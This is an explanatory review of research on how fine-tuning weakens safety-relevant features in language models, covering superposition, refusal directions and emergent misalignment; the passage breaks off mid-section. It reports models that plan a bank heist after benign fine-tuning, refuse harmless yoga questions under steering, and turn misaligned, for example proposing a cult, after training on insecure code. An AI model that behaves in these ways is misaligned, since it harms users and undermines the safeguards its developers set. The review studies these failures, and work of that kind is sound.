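# Do safety-relevant features get crowded out as language models learn more skills?

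## Features, superposition and what counts as a safety feature

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To make a chat assistant, developers train the network on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) to follow instructions, answer truthfully and refuse to help with harm. Many then train the same network further on programming, mathematics, medicine or one company's house style. The network stays the same size throughout. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta that appears in much of this research, has 32 layers and represents each token by 4,096 numbers at each layer, both before and after any further training.

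A model's width is fixed, but the number of things it must represent grows as it learns more skills. The worry is that whatever inside the model supports harmlessness, honesty and refusal gets crowded out. Safety training does sometimes wear off in a way that fits this worry. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked a Llama model for instructions on robbing a bank, and it refused. After they trained it briefly on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers, its reply to the same request opened with a plan for the heist. When they instead trained it on 1,600 examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it still refused. Neither dataset contains anything that condones bank robbery. The two runs had the same width and the same number of examples,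 which suggests that the amount of new training alone does not decide the outcome.

### Features as directions

When a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation, and passes it to the next layer. We can picture an activation with 4,096 numbers as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

Researchers describe the contents of an activation in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input or of the answer the model is about to give, such as the text being in French, the speaker being angry or the request being dangerous. Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction, and that the activation is the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. This can be written as *h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + …, where *h* is the activation, each *f* is a feature's value and each *w*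 is its direction. The best-known evidence comes from older models that represent single words as vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave this picture the form most later work uses. They acknowledged that "feature" is hard to define and considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property a person could understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the last without committing to it. The lack of a firm definition does little harm in studies of a single named feature, but it is more of a problem when researchers count features and compare the total with the number of dimensions.

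A later layer can recover a feature's value by measuring how far the activation extends along that feature's direction, a step called the readout. Other features don't interfere with the readout when all the directions are perpendicular, but a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably tracks far more properties than that. It can fit more features by letting their directions overlap slightly, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Representing more features than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition.

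When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, the features interfere with each other. Suppose two feature directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Whenever the second feature is active at strength 1, it adds 0.1 to the reading of the first. A network can tolerate such errors if most features are inactive most of the time. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active on most inputs, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

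*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, in which two features, *f*₁ and *f*₂, share a single dimension. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and each is on with a small probability *p*, independently of the other. The network stores feature 1 as +1 and feature 2 as −1, so the activation is *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. The next layer reads a positive value as feature 1 being on and a negative value as feature 2 being on. This is correct unless both features are on, which happens with probability *p*². They then cancel, so *h* is zero and the next layer reads both as off. If each feature is on for one input in a hundred, the network makes an error on one input in ten thousand. If it used the dimension only for feature 1, it would miss feature 2 on one input in a hundred.

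Suppose feature 1 marks dangerous requests and feature 2 marks some construction in a programming language. The model then misses the 1% of dangerous requests that contain the construction. If further training on code makes feature 2 fire on 30% of inputs, the model misses 30% of dangerous requests, even though feature 1 itself hasn't changed.

Real networks may not be that fragile. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear what carries over from their toy networks to real ones. A space with a few thousand dimensions also has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions. Still, new learning can affect old features through overlap. According to *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026), an update that strengthens one direction may disturb another that shares space with it.

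### Four things a safety feature might be

A "safety-relevant feature" can be one that represents harmfulness, the model's tendency to refuse, truth, or the limits of the model's knowledge. These features may have different directions in activation space, and one may weaken while the others don't.

Much of the research starts from refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations over each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

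*r* = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

To find the refusal direction, the researchers averaged activations at the tokens that close the chat template, which are fixed tokens between the user's text and the assistant's reply. They computed a candidate direction for every layer and every such token, and kept the one that controlled refusal most effectively on a separate set of instructions. Adding this direction to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The method worked in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

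That subtraction is ambiguous. A well-behaved model refuses nearly all harmful requests and answers nearly all harmless ones, so the difference between the averages could represent "this is harmful" or "I am about to refuse". *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by examining harmful requests the model accepted and harmless ones it refused. At the last token of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of what the model did next. At the last token of the template, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. Doing the same subtraction at the request's last token therefore gives a different direction, the harmfulness direction.

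Grouping alone is weak evidence, because a model that accepts a harmful request may have misjudged it. Zhao and colleagues therefore also took a harmless request, appended the question of whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction flipped the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No", even though the same push makes the model refuse when given the request alone. In a longer post, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, they add that the harmfulness direction varies more across categories of risk than the refusal direction does.

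Later work suggests that refusal involves more than the "single direction" in the 2024 title. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found several that work independently of one another, as well as whole cones of directions that control refusal. A cone here is the set of directions made by mixing a few basic ones in any positive proportions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. Typical cosine similarities between these directions were only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet pushing along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style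 of the refusal. A study that follows one refusal direction through training therefore tracks only part of the mechanism, though that is probably enough if the question is just whether the model refuses.

For truth, the corresponding object is a direction that separates true statements from false ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that such directions exist but work only in certain layers and for certain kinds of statement. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a classifier trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from the fourth layer on. But in layers 4 to 10 it mislabelled nearly all negated sentences, marking true ones false and false ones true, and it began to handle both kinds only in the middle layers. For arithmetic, a usable direction emerged much later in the network. Truth directions also don't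 establish honesty, because a model can represent whether a statement is true without that determining whether it will assert it, much as it can recognise harm without that determining whether it will refuse.

The clearest evidence that language models represent whether they know about something comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The study used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a long learned list. Some latents fired almost only on names the model could recall facts about, and others almost only on names it could not, such as Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player. Strengthening an "unknown" latent made the small chat model Gemma 2 2B decline nearly every question in a test set, and strengthening a "known" latent made it invent facts about Wilson Brown. The SAEs came from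 the base model, before any chat training, so fine-tuning seems to have put an existing feature to a new use. A feature that matters for safety therefore need not be a late and fragile addition.

Refusals due to lack of knowledge overlap with refusals due to harm. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 matched sets of questions and compared the direction for "I don't know" with the direction for "I won't". Across six models, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Parts specific to each type of refusal became prominent in the upper layers. Training that alters one type could therefore easily alter the other.

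### How researchers look for a change

Most of the relevant experiments use benign fine-tuning, which is further training on data with nothing harmful in them. Weakened refusals are harder to explain after benign fine-tuning than after training on harmful examples. To save computing power, many experimenters use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a compact correction to them. A full correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights has about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, the setting Cao and colleagues chose, LoRA builds the correction from two smaller tables with about 131,000 numbers in total.

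To find out whether a model still has a feature after fine-tuning, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier that takes an activation and predicts a label such as "harmful". Cao and colleagues fitted their probes on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests and tested them on 288 more of each. A frozen probe is fitted on the original model and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned one, to test whether the information is still in the same place. Researchers can also fit a new probe on the fine-tuned model, called a refit probe, to test whether the information is present in some form a probe can read.

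A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but the model may not use it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that work between 2016 and 2019 produced a rich catalogue of such information, and they urge care in drawing conclusions from its presence. A failed probe doesn't prove that information is absent. In the one-dimensional example above, both features can be read using a cut-off at zero, but the best purely linear readout captures only half the variance of each, however rare the features are.

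A probe also requires someone to name the property in advance. SAEs do not require this, which makes them attractive for surveying what training has changed. However, a latent is only an estimate of a feature, and an SAE may split one of the network's features into several latents.

The standard behavioural measure is the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model helps with. Many papers call it the attack success rate. Another language model usually judges the answers. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, two judge models from different families agreed on 98.7% of the LoRA models' answers. Judges agree more easily when the criterion is clear, but criteria differ between studies. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) distinguishes whether a model did what the request asked from whether its output could cause harm. Under its annotation rule, steps towards a weapon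 count even if they would not work, whereas fake news counts only if harm is plausible. The difference between a rate of 30% in one study and 40% in another may therefore be due only to the use of different judges.

### Three meanings of "crowded out"

A rise in harmful compliance does not show what happened inside the model. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) analyses how networks lose old skills while learning new ones, and its terms can be used to distinguish three things that "crowded out" might mean.

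The most literal form of crowding out is a loss of allocated capacity, which measures from 0 to 1 how exclusively a feature holds its direction. A feature loses capacity when other features' directions turn towards its own. If it already overlaps with others, it also loses capacity when its vector shrinks or theirs grow. Readings of the feature then become noisier, and Masip and colleagues argue that later layers cannot undo the damage. If so, a refit probe should also do worse. But this test is coarse, because a probe may still make easy distinctions, such as telling a bank robbery from a cake recipe, perfectly after a moderate loss.

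Displacement is a milder outcome, in which the feature keeps its capacity but is represented along a different direction. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, recomputed the refusal direction at intervals while they fine-tuned three models on reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue. It drifted from its starting point in all three, most sharply early in training. If a feature has been displaced, a frozen probe fails to detect it but a refit probe succeeds. Displacement harms behaviour only if the later layers still read from the old direction.

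The remaining possibility is that the feature is exactly where it was, at full strength, but the readout, the computation that used to turn it into a refusal, has changed and no longer works. Both probes then succeed, but the model complies anyway. Masip and colleagues point out that realigning the readout can repair this failure if the feature has kept its capacity.

In a real model the second and third diagnoses can be hard to tell apart, because the readout of one feature helps to produce the next. The refusal feature at the end of the template presumably depends in part on a readout of harmfulness a few tokens earlier. If that readout fails, a researcher who looks only at the refusal direction will see a safety feature fading, even though the model still recognizes harm at the tokens of the request.

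## The view that new skills take capacity from safety features

According to the capacity view, models become less safe as they learn new skills because each layer has limited capacity, and training gives it to the features that most reduce the loss, a measure of the model's error. A model that learns to program needs features for programming languages, data structures and common bugs, but a feature that detects requests for bomb recipes does nothing to reduce the loss in that training. That feature therefore loses capacity until the model misses requests it used to catch.

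If the view is right, the damage should grow with the number of skills, and repairing the later layers wouldn't help much.

### A fixed total

The claim that room is limited has a precise version. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, took a measure from the toy-model work of Elhage and colleagues and used it to define the capacity allocated to a feature. Let φᵢ be the vector of feature *i*. It points along the feature's direction, and its length shows how strongly the layer encodes the feature. The allocated capacity is

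*C*ᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²

The dot product φᵢ·φⱼ is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The sum covers every feature in the layer, including feature *i* itself, so *C*ᵢ is 1 when feature *i* is perpendicular to all the others and falls towards 0 as its total overlap with them grows.

Suppose three features have vectors of length 1 in a plane, at 120° to one another. The cosine between any two is −0.5, so each feature has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. If five features point to the corners of a regular pentagon, the denominator is 2.5 and each has a capacity of 0.4. The total is 2 in both cases, the number of dimensions in a plane. Going from three features to five illustrates the capacity view, because the combined capacity of the original three falls from 2 to 1.2 and the two new features have the other 0.8.

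A feature can also lose capacity without changing direction. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 between them each have a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If the first shrinks to half its length, its dot product with itself falls to 0.25, and so does its dot product with its neighbour. Its capacity falls to 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.0625) = 0.5, while the neighbour's rises to 0.94. If the two vectors were perpendicular, shrinking the first would not reduce its capacity.

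Scherlis and colleagues proved that the capacities in a layer never add up to more than its number of dimensions, *D*. One way to prove this is to list, for each of *N* features, its dot products with all *N* features. Each list is a vector in *N*-dimensional space, but all the lists lie in a subspace with at most *D* dimensions because the feature vectors themselves have only *D* dimensions. Feature *i*'s capacity, *C*ᵢ, is the squared cosine of the angle between its list and the *i*-th axis. This is at most the squared length of the projection onto the subspace of a unit vector along that axis. Over all *N* axes, these squared lengths add up to the dimension of the subspace, which is at most *D*.

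If features vary independently and by equal amounts, *C*ᵢ is also the share of a feature's variance that a simple readout along that feature's direction recovers.

### Which features lose

A limit on total capacity does not determine how training divides it among features. Scherlis and colleagues studied this allocation in a small network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features with fewer neurons than features, where each feature's weight is its importance. At the best allocation, a slight increase in capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. As a result, features with importance above a threshold λ get a dimension of their own, those far below it get nothing, and those in between share dimensions.

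The width of the middle band depends on how rarely features are active. A feature gets no capacity if its importance is below 2λ/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a quantity is usually zero and occasionally large. In the paper's set-up, features active on 10% of inputs have a kurtosis of 18, and those active on 1% have a kurtosis of 180. If the kurtosis is 3 or less, no features share dimensions, and the network keeps only the *D* most important.

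Their formula shows what crowding out would look like. Suppose a layer has 100 dimensions and 200 features, each active on 10% of inputs. All have importance 1 except one, which stands in for a safety feature and has importance 0.5. At the optimum, an ordinary feature gets 0.50 of a dimension and the safety feature gets 0.18. Adding 200 more features of importance 1 halves the ordinary share to 0.25 but cuts the safety feature's share by two thirds, to 0.06. At about 750 features, the safety feature's share reaches zero. The capacity view requires this disproportionate loss for less important features. But if every feature is active on only 1% of inputs, the safety feature's share doesn't reach zero until there are roughly 8,850 features in total.

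A network can fail to represent a rare feature even when it is as important as the common ones. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained toy networks on 10,000 equally important features and varied how often each one fired. When the layer was too narrow for all of them, some features had vectors of almost zero length, and rare features were the most likely to. When the layer was wide enough, no feature's vector was close to zero length, but the frequent features still occupied more dimensions.

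### Are safety features the ones that lose?

Applying these results to safety requires assuming that safety features are rare or unimportant during skill training. The training data gives this assumption some support. In benign fine-tuning, a model is not rewarded for recognising or refusing harmful requests, and a detector for weapons questions should almost never activate on school mathematics.

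But this is an inference from what the data contain. The toy networks had no safety features, and neither study measured how often such features fire in a language model or how much the loss depends on them. Some safety features may also help predict ordinary text. Medical writing and computer-security code both deal with danger, and a model that represents danger can presumably predict them better. The latents that Ferrando and colleagues found for known and unknown names were present before chat training, which suggests that they help predict plain text too.

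The toy results also describe a network after long training on a fixed mixture of data. Fine-tuning starts from a network that already works and is often brief, so a few hundred updates may not bring it close to the best allocation of capacity for the new data. The result then depends on which way each update pushes the existing features, and rarity has a different effect here.

### What an update does to an old feature

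Masip and colleagues worked this out for a network that learns task A and then task B. The network represents known features as vectors in a small space, and each task has a readout, a vector *w* that combines the features into an answer. Training on task B adjusts both the new readout and the feature vectors. For an average update, their result amounts to

change in φᵢ = −η × (E[*ŷf*ᵢ] − E[*yf*ᵢ]) × *w*

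Here η is the step size, *f*ᵢ is the feature's value, *ŷ* is the network's answer, *y* is the correct answer, and E is the average over task B's data. The bracket compares the answers the network gives when the feature is active with the answers it should give. If they differ, the feature vector moves along the new task's readout. This may turn the vector towards other features, which increases overlap, or shorten it, which Masip and colleagues call fading.

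A feature that never fires on task B has a value of zero throughout, so both averages are zero and its vector doesn't move. This is the best case for an old feature, but the protection is incomplete because other features' vectors can still turn towards it.

An old feature is at risk when it fires on the new data. Suppose a danger feature fires at strength 1 on a tenth of task B's inputs, and the network's answer on those inputs averages 0.5 when it should average 0. The bracket is then 0.05. If the feature instead fires on one input in a thousand, the bracket is a hundred times smaller. Rarity therefore protects a feature from these updates, even though it counts against the feature in the long-run allocation of Guo and colleagues. A safety feature is most exposed if it fires regularly during skill training but isn't useful for the skill.

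Masip and colleagues tested this with 80 features in 20 dimensions and five tasks learned in sequence. They measured forgetting as the fraction of the original performance that later training removed. When each task used its own features, forgetting was close to zero. When the tasks shared all their features, forgetting was 0.21 if the features kept their old meaning in the new task, 0.33 if their meaning was reversed, and 0.36 if they still fired but had no bearing on the new answers. The theory had identified reversed meanings as the worst case, but irrelevance was slightly worse, apparently because nothing in the new task trained the network to keep those features readable.

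This is the best experimental support for the capacity view from research on toy models, but much of the forgetting was not a loss of capacity. When tasks shared half their features, with unrelated meanings, performance fell by 0.26 but probe accuracy fell by only 0.12, so more than half of the apparent loss was in the readout. When the meanings were reversed, probe accuracy fell by 0.16 even though the features' allocated capacity rose, because the new task had rearranged the overlaps so that errors no longer canceled. Allocated capacity is therefore an imperfect predictor of what a probe can read.

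Three other factors can make things worse:

- **Weight decay.** This common training setting shrinks every weight a little at each step. A feature that the new task never uses gets no update to restore its length, so it fades. Under LoRA the risk is smaller, because weight decay shrinks only the correction.
- **Many readouts at once.** An old feature is out of the way if it is perpendicular to every readout that the new training adjusts. In 20 dimensions, one readout leaves 19 such dimensions, and five readouts can leave as few as 15. When Masip and colleagues added readouts, features lost more capacity and forgetting increased.
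- **Depth.** They also added layers to the part of the network that produces the features. Where tasks shared features, this destroyed most of the old features' capacity. They suggest that keeping a feature's direction requires many layers to stay coordinated, whereas any single layer can shorten it.

The pressure from most readouts in a language model is tiny, even though no direction can be perpendicular to them all. The last layer of Llama-3.1, for example, has a readout for each of about 128,000 possible tokens but only 4,096 dimensions. Masip and colleagues show that, under the loss function language models normally use, the push against an old output is proportional to the probability the network currently gives it. A chat model answering a coding question already gives "I'm sorry, but I can't" almost no probability, so training on that question does little to suppress it.

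Outside the toy setting, the researchers studied a small image classifier, six layers deep and 128 numbers wide, as it learned five tasks in turn, each with two kinds of object. They estimated its features with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one set of latents for several versions of a network. In the last layers, the features that mattered for early tasks kept fairly distinct directions but faded, meaning their vectors became shorter. The researchers then rebuilt each old readout from the features' current vectors. This restored accuracy for the first task but barely helped the others, so fading seems to have caused most of the lost accuracy. They had switched off weight decay, so the fading came from the training updates. Two earlier layers gained capacity over the same period.

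In that experiment each task had its own output layer. When all ten kinds of object shared one output layer, overlap mattered more and features shortened less sharply. The shared-layer version is probably the closer comparison to a language model, which also uses a single output layer. Masip and colleagues call the results preliminary, which seems fair given that they come from one small network and a crosscoder with only 192 latents.

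### Overlap hurts weak features most

If crowding alone caused forgetting, features that overlap more with others should be forgotten more. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* tests this prediction in a network that had to represent 50 known features in as few as five dimensions. The network learned tasks one after another, each with its own features. At every stage, the researchers recorded each feature's strength (the length of its vector) and its overlap with all the others. They then fitted an equation that predicts how fast the strength changes.

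Overlap between features rose as the networks learned more tasks, except for a brief dip at the start of each one. Features lost strength fastest when they were both weak and heavily overlapped. Strong features held up well even when they overlapped heavily with others. Networks whose features were active less often had more overlap, but they did not necessarily forget more.

The researchers present this as a correction to the idea that more superposition means more forgetting. It also fits the capacity view better than it first appears, because weak, overlapped features have low capacity. In the researchers' notation, a feature with strength *R* and overlap *S* has an allocated capacity of *R*² / (*R*² + *S*). With an overlap of 1, a feature of strength 1 has a capacity of 0.5, while one of strength 3 has 0.9. The experiment then suggests that features with little capacity later lose more,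 and that well-established features are fairly safe.

On this evidence, the main refusal direction seems less likely to be crowded out than a feature for a narrow category of risk that appeared in only a handful of safety examples. The refusal direction separates harmful from harmless requests clearly enough for simple averaging to find it in many models, which suggests that it is a strong feature. None of these studies measured the strength of either kind of feature.

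Several features of the experiment limit how far the result generalizes. All features were active equally often, so the experiment could not test whether rare ones are affected more. The tasks had separate features, so it also left out the sharing that did the most harm in Masip and colleagues' network. The researchers measured the length of vectors but did not check whether that length predicts accuracy on old tasks. The exact terms of the fitted equation varied between runs, although the direction of the main effects was stable. The network also trained with replay, so it kept seeing some old examples. Ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't include old examples, and strong features might last less well without them.

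### Does a smaller share matter?

Even if new skills reduce the capacity of safety features, the model becomes less safe only if the smaller share makes those features harder to use. Shi and colleagues point out that allocated capacity describes the geometry of the vectors. It does not limit a model's loss or show whether the model uses a feature. In the network that Scherlis and colleagues analysed, lower capacity did raise the loss directly, but that depended on the task they gave it.

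A feature can have low capacity and still be useful. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions and 40,960 features of length 1, spread as evenly as possible. Each feature has a capacity of only 0.1, even though the typical cosine between two features is only about 0.015. Capacity is low because the formula adds up each feature's small overlaps with more than 40,000 others.

Only features that are active at the time interfere with the reading of another feature. If 100 are active at strength 1, and their overlaps are as likely to be positive as negative, they add a typical error of about 0.148, which is small enough for a later layer to distinguish a value of 1 from a value of 0. If the model then learns enough skills to double the number of features, with 100 still active at once, every feature's capacity halves to 0.05, but the typical error only rises to 0.152. If the number of active features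 doubled as well, the error would reach about 0.22.

In the toy networks of Guo and colleagues, the width needed to represent every feature also grows roughly in proportion to the number of features active at once, but only logarithmically with the total number. By that rule, if 50 of 10,000 features are active at once, doubling the total raises the required width by about 13%, while doubling the number active raises it by about 74%.

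The simple version of the capacity view has a serious problem, because features should interfere mainly when they are active together. A request for help with robbing a bank probably activates few of the features a model acquired by learning to program, so those features should add little noise to the model's detection of danger. A request for help with malware would activate programming features and danger features together, so it should produce more interference. If interference weakens safety, a model trained on code should start missing malicious coding requests well before it starts missing requests for help with bank robbery.

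How later layers read features also matters. Shi and colleagues extend their two-feature example to three features whose directions are 120° apart, each with a capacity of 2/3. A readout that sets negative values to zero recovers a feature's value exactly if no other feature is active. If all three are equally active, they cancel, and no readout can distinguish this from none being active.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "capacity", which researchers use for several different limits. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities, and adding features affects them differently:

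| What "capacity" refers to | What happens when the number of features grows but the number active at once does not |
|---|---|
| Number of features per dimension | It rises, but this alone says nothing about how readable they are |
| Allocated capacity | The average share per feature falls once the total has reached its limit |
| Smallest achievable value of the worst overlap between two features | It hardly changes once features far outnumber dimensions |
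| Width needed for one linear readout to recover all features | It grows logarithmically with the total, but roughly with the square of the number active |
| Width needed by a method that searches for the few active features | It grows logarithmically with the total, and about in proportion to the number active |
| Number of distinguishable activation states | It stays the same, since width and numerical precision determine it |
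| Number of new features a network can compute from existing ones | The network comes closer to a limit that depends on its width, depth and weights |

The last row may support the capacity view better than allocated capacity does. A skill requires computation as well as storage, and computation uses weights, which are also limited. A network could have plenty of room to represent danger and still lose the weights that compute that representation. However, the limits that Shi and colleagues report here apply to particular families of logical functions, and nobody has derived one for refusing harmful requests.

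It is also unclear whether language models are short of capacity. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to measure how many features a network uses. They ran a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations, calculated a number of "effective features" from how evenly the activity was spread over the latents, and compared it with the number of neurons. In toy models, their estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with the known answer.

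They then trained image classifiers to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to fool a network. Networks with easy tasks and spare capacity responded by using more features, while those with hard tasks or little capacity used fewer. The capacity view depends on language models being in the second group, but fine-tuning on a few thousand examples might instead use spare capacity.

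Allocated capacity is hard to measure directly in a language model because the formula needs the vector of every feature in the layer. These vectors are known in a toy model, but in a real model researchers have to estimate them with a sparse autoencoder or crosscoder. If the tool misses a feature, that feature is left out of the formula's sum, and the measured capacity of any feature that overlaps it is too high. A fall in a safety feature's measured capacity after fine-tuning could therefore mean that the feature lost capacity, or only that the tool found more of the features that overlap it.

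## The view that new learning disturbs safety features it overlaps with

According to the overlap view, the harm to safety features depends on which features a task changes, not on how full the model is. When training strengthens or weakens one feature, the change spreads to other features whose directions overlap with it. One narrow skill could therefore seriously damage refusal if it used a nearby direction, even if a hundred other new skills left refusal intact because their directions were perpendicular to it. This might explain why Cao and colleagues' Llama model stopped refusing the bank-robbery request after training on Alpaca but not after training on GSM8K.

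The same process can strengthen harmful features, so a model could become less safe even if its safety features lost nothing.

### How a change in one feature reaches another

The clearest case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow, flawed data starts to behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after models they had fine-tuned on code with security holes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to overlap between features.

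Their derivation is short. Suppose a later layer reads feature *j* by taking the dot product of its direction, *w*ⱼ, with the activation. Training on insecure code then moves the activation by an amount α along the insecure-code direction, *v*. If both directions have length 1, the reading of feature *j* changes by

Δ*f*ⱼ = *w*ⱼ · (α*v*) = α × (cosine similarity of *w*ⱼ and *v*)

This is the interference described earlier, except that training has now built the shift into the model. In Gemma 2 2B, features for toxic text had a cosine similarity of 0.209 with features for insecure code and 0.047 with features for secure code. Raising the insecure-code feature by 1 therefore raises the toxic feature by 0.209, while raising the secure-code feature by 1 raises it by 0.047. If the toxic feature had to rise by 0.5 to affect the model's answers, training would have to raise the insecure-code feature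 by 2.4 or the secure-code feature by 10.6.

The formula also applies to lost refusals. If a new skill's direction has a cosine similarity of −0.2 with the refusal direction, each unit of the new feature lowers the refusal reading by 0.2. Minegishi and colleagues measured only increases in the strength of harmful features, so applying the formula to refusal goes beyond their measurements.

The derivation starts from the assumption that training shifts the activation along the insecure-code direction, without explaining why this would happen on a question that contains no code. Minegishi and colleagues found signs of such a shift when they measured Gemma 2 2B's activations on general questions at intervals during training. The activations moved towards the insecure-code and toxic features but not towards the secure-code ones, and misaligned answers became more common over the same period.

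### Testing the formula on insecure code

Minegishi and colleagues found the features using sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained. They showed each model examples of secure and insecure code and kept the 100 latents whose activity correlated most strongly with the "insecure" label. They used the same method to find the secure-code latents, and to find the toxic latents from text with high and low toxicity scores. They measured the similarity of two groups by averaging the highest cosines between their latents, so the measure reflects the most similar pairs rather than typical ones.

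Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions. If we compare one random direction with 100 others in a space of that size, the closest will have a cosine of about 0.05. Secure-code latents are therefore about as close to toxic latents as we would expect by chance, and insecure-code latents are about four times closer.

The researchers then fine-tuned five models on each kind of code and asked them eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" Another model, GPT-4o, scored the answers from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. None of the models gave a misaligned answer before fine-tuning.

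| Model | Similarity to toxic latents: secure code | Similarity to toxic latents: insecure code | Misaligned answers after secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

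In every model, insecure code was closer to the toxic latents and produced more misaligned answers. Other bad data fit the same pattern. When the researchers trained Gemma 2 2B on incorrect health, career or legal advice, the similarities were higher than for insecure code (0.254 to 0.280), and the model gave 297 to 419 misaligned answers.

The formula does much worse at predicting which models are most affected. Llama-3.1 8B had the highest similarity of the five but gave fewer than half as many misaligned answers as gpt-oss 20B. Across all five models, the correlation between similarity and misaligned answers after training on insecure code is about 0.03. The three Gemma models fall in the expected order, but they also differ in size. Each model has its own sparse autoencoders, so similarities from different model families may not be comparable.

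Secure code is also a problem for this view. It was no closer to the toxic latents than expected by chance, yet Gemma 2 2B gave 56 misaligned answers after training on it. Something other than overlap with the toxic latents must have caused many of those answers.

The choice of toxic latents may be part of the reason. The researchers found that most of the words these latents made more likely were swear words, but the misaligned answers they quote are mostly not abusive in that way. One proposes starting a cult, and another calls AIs superior to humans. The toxic latents are probably a rough stand-in for whatever feature produces such answers.

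Minegishi and colleagues also used the similarities to filter training data. They mixed secure and insecure code and removed the half of the examples whose activations were closest to the toxic latents. This reduced the number of misaligned answers from 87 to 57 in Gemma 2 2B and from 62 to 27 in Gemma 2 9B. Removing half at random left 84 and 53, respectively.

The filter may have worked by removing insecure code, since 57 misaligned answers is almost exactly what training on secure code alone produced. But the model predicted insecure code about as well after filtering as after random removal, which suggests that plenty of insecure examples remained. However, a filter based on a language model's ratings of how dangerous each example was did nearly as well, with 59 misaligned answers. The filtering result shows that similarity to toxic latents is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show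 that the overlap causes the misalignment.

### Why random updates would do little harm

Minegishi and colleagues worked with activations, but the same question arises for the model's weights, where a direction is a particular combination of changes to all of them. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked how much damage fine-tuning would do if it moved the weights in a random direction.

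They measured damage as the drop in the log-probability that the model gives to the responses its developers want, such as refusals. They assumed that the original model was already as good as possible by this measure, so a small change does damage that grows with the square of its size:

damage ≈ ½ Δθᵀ *F* Δθ

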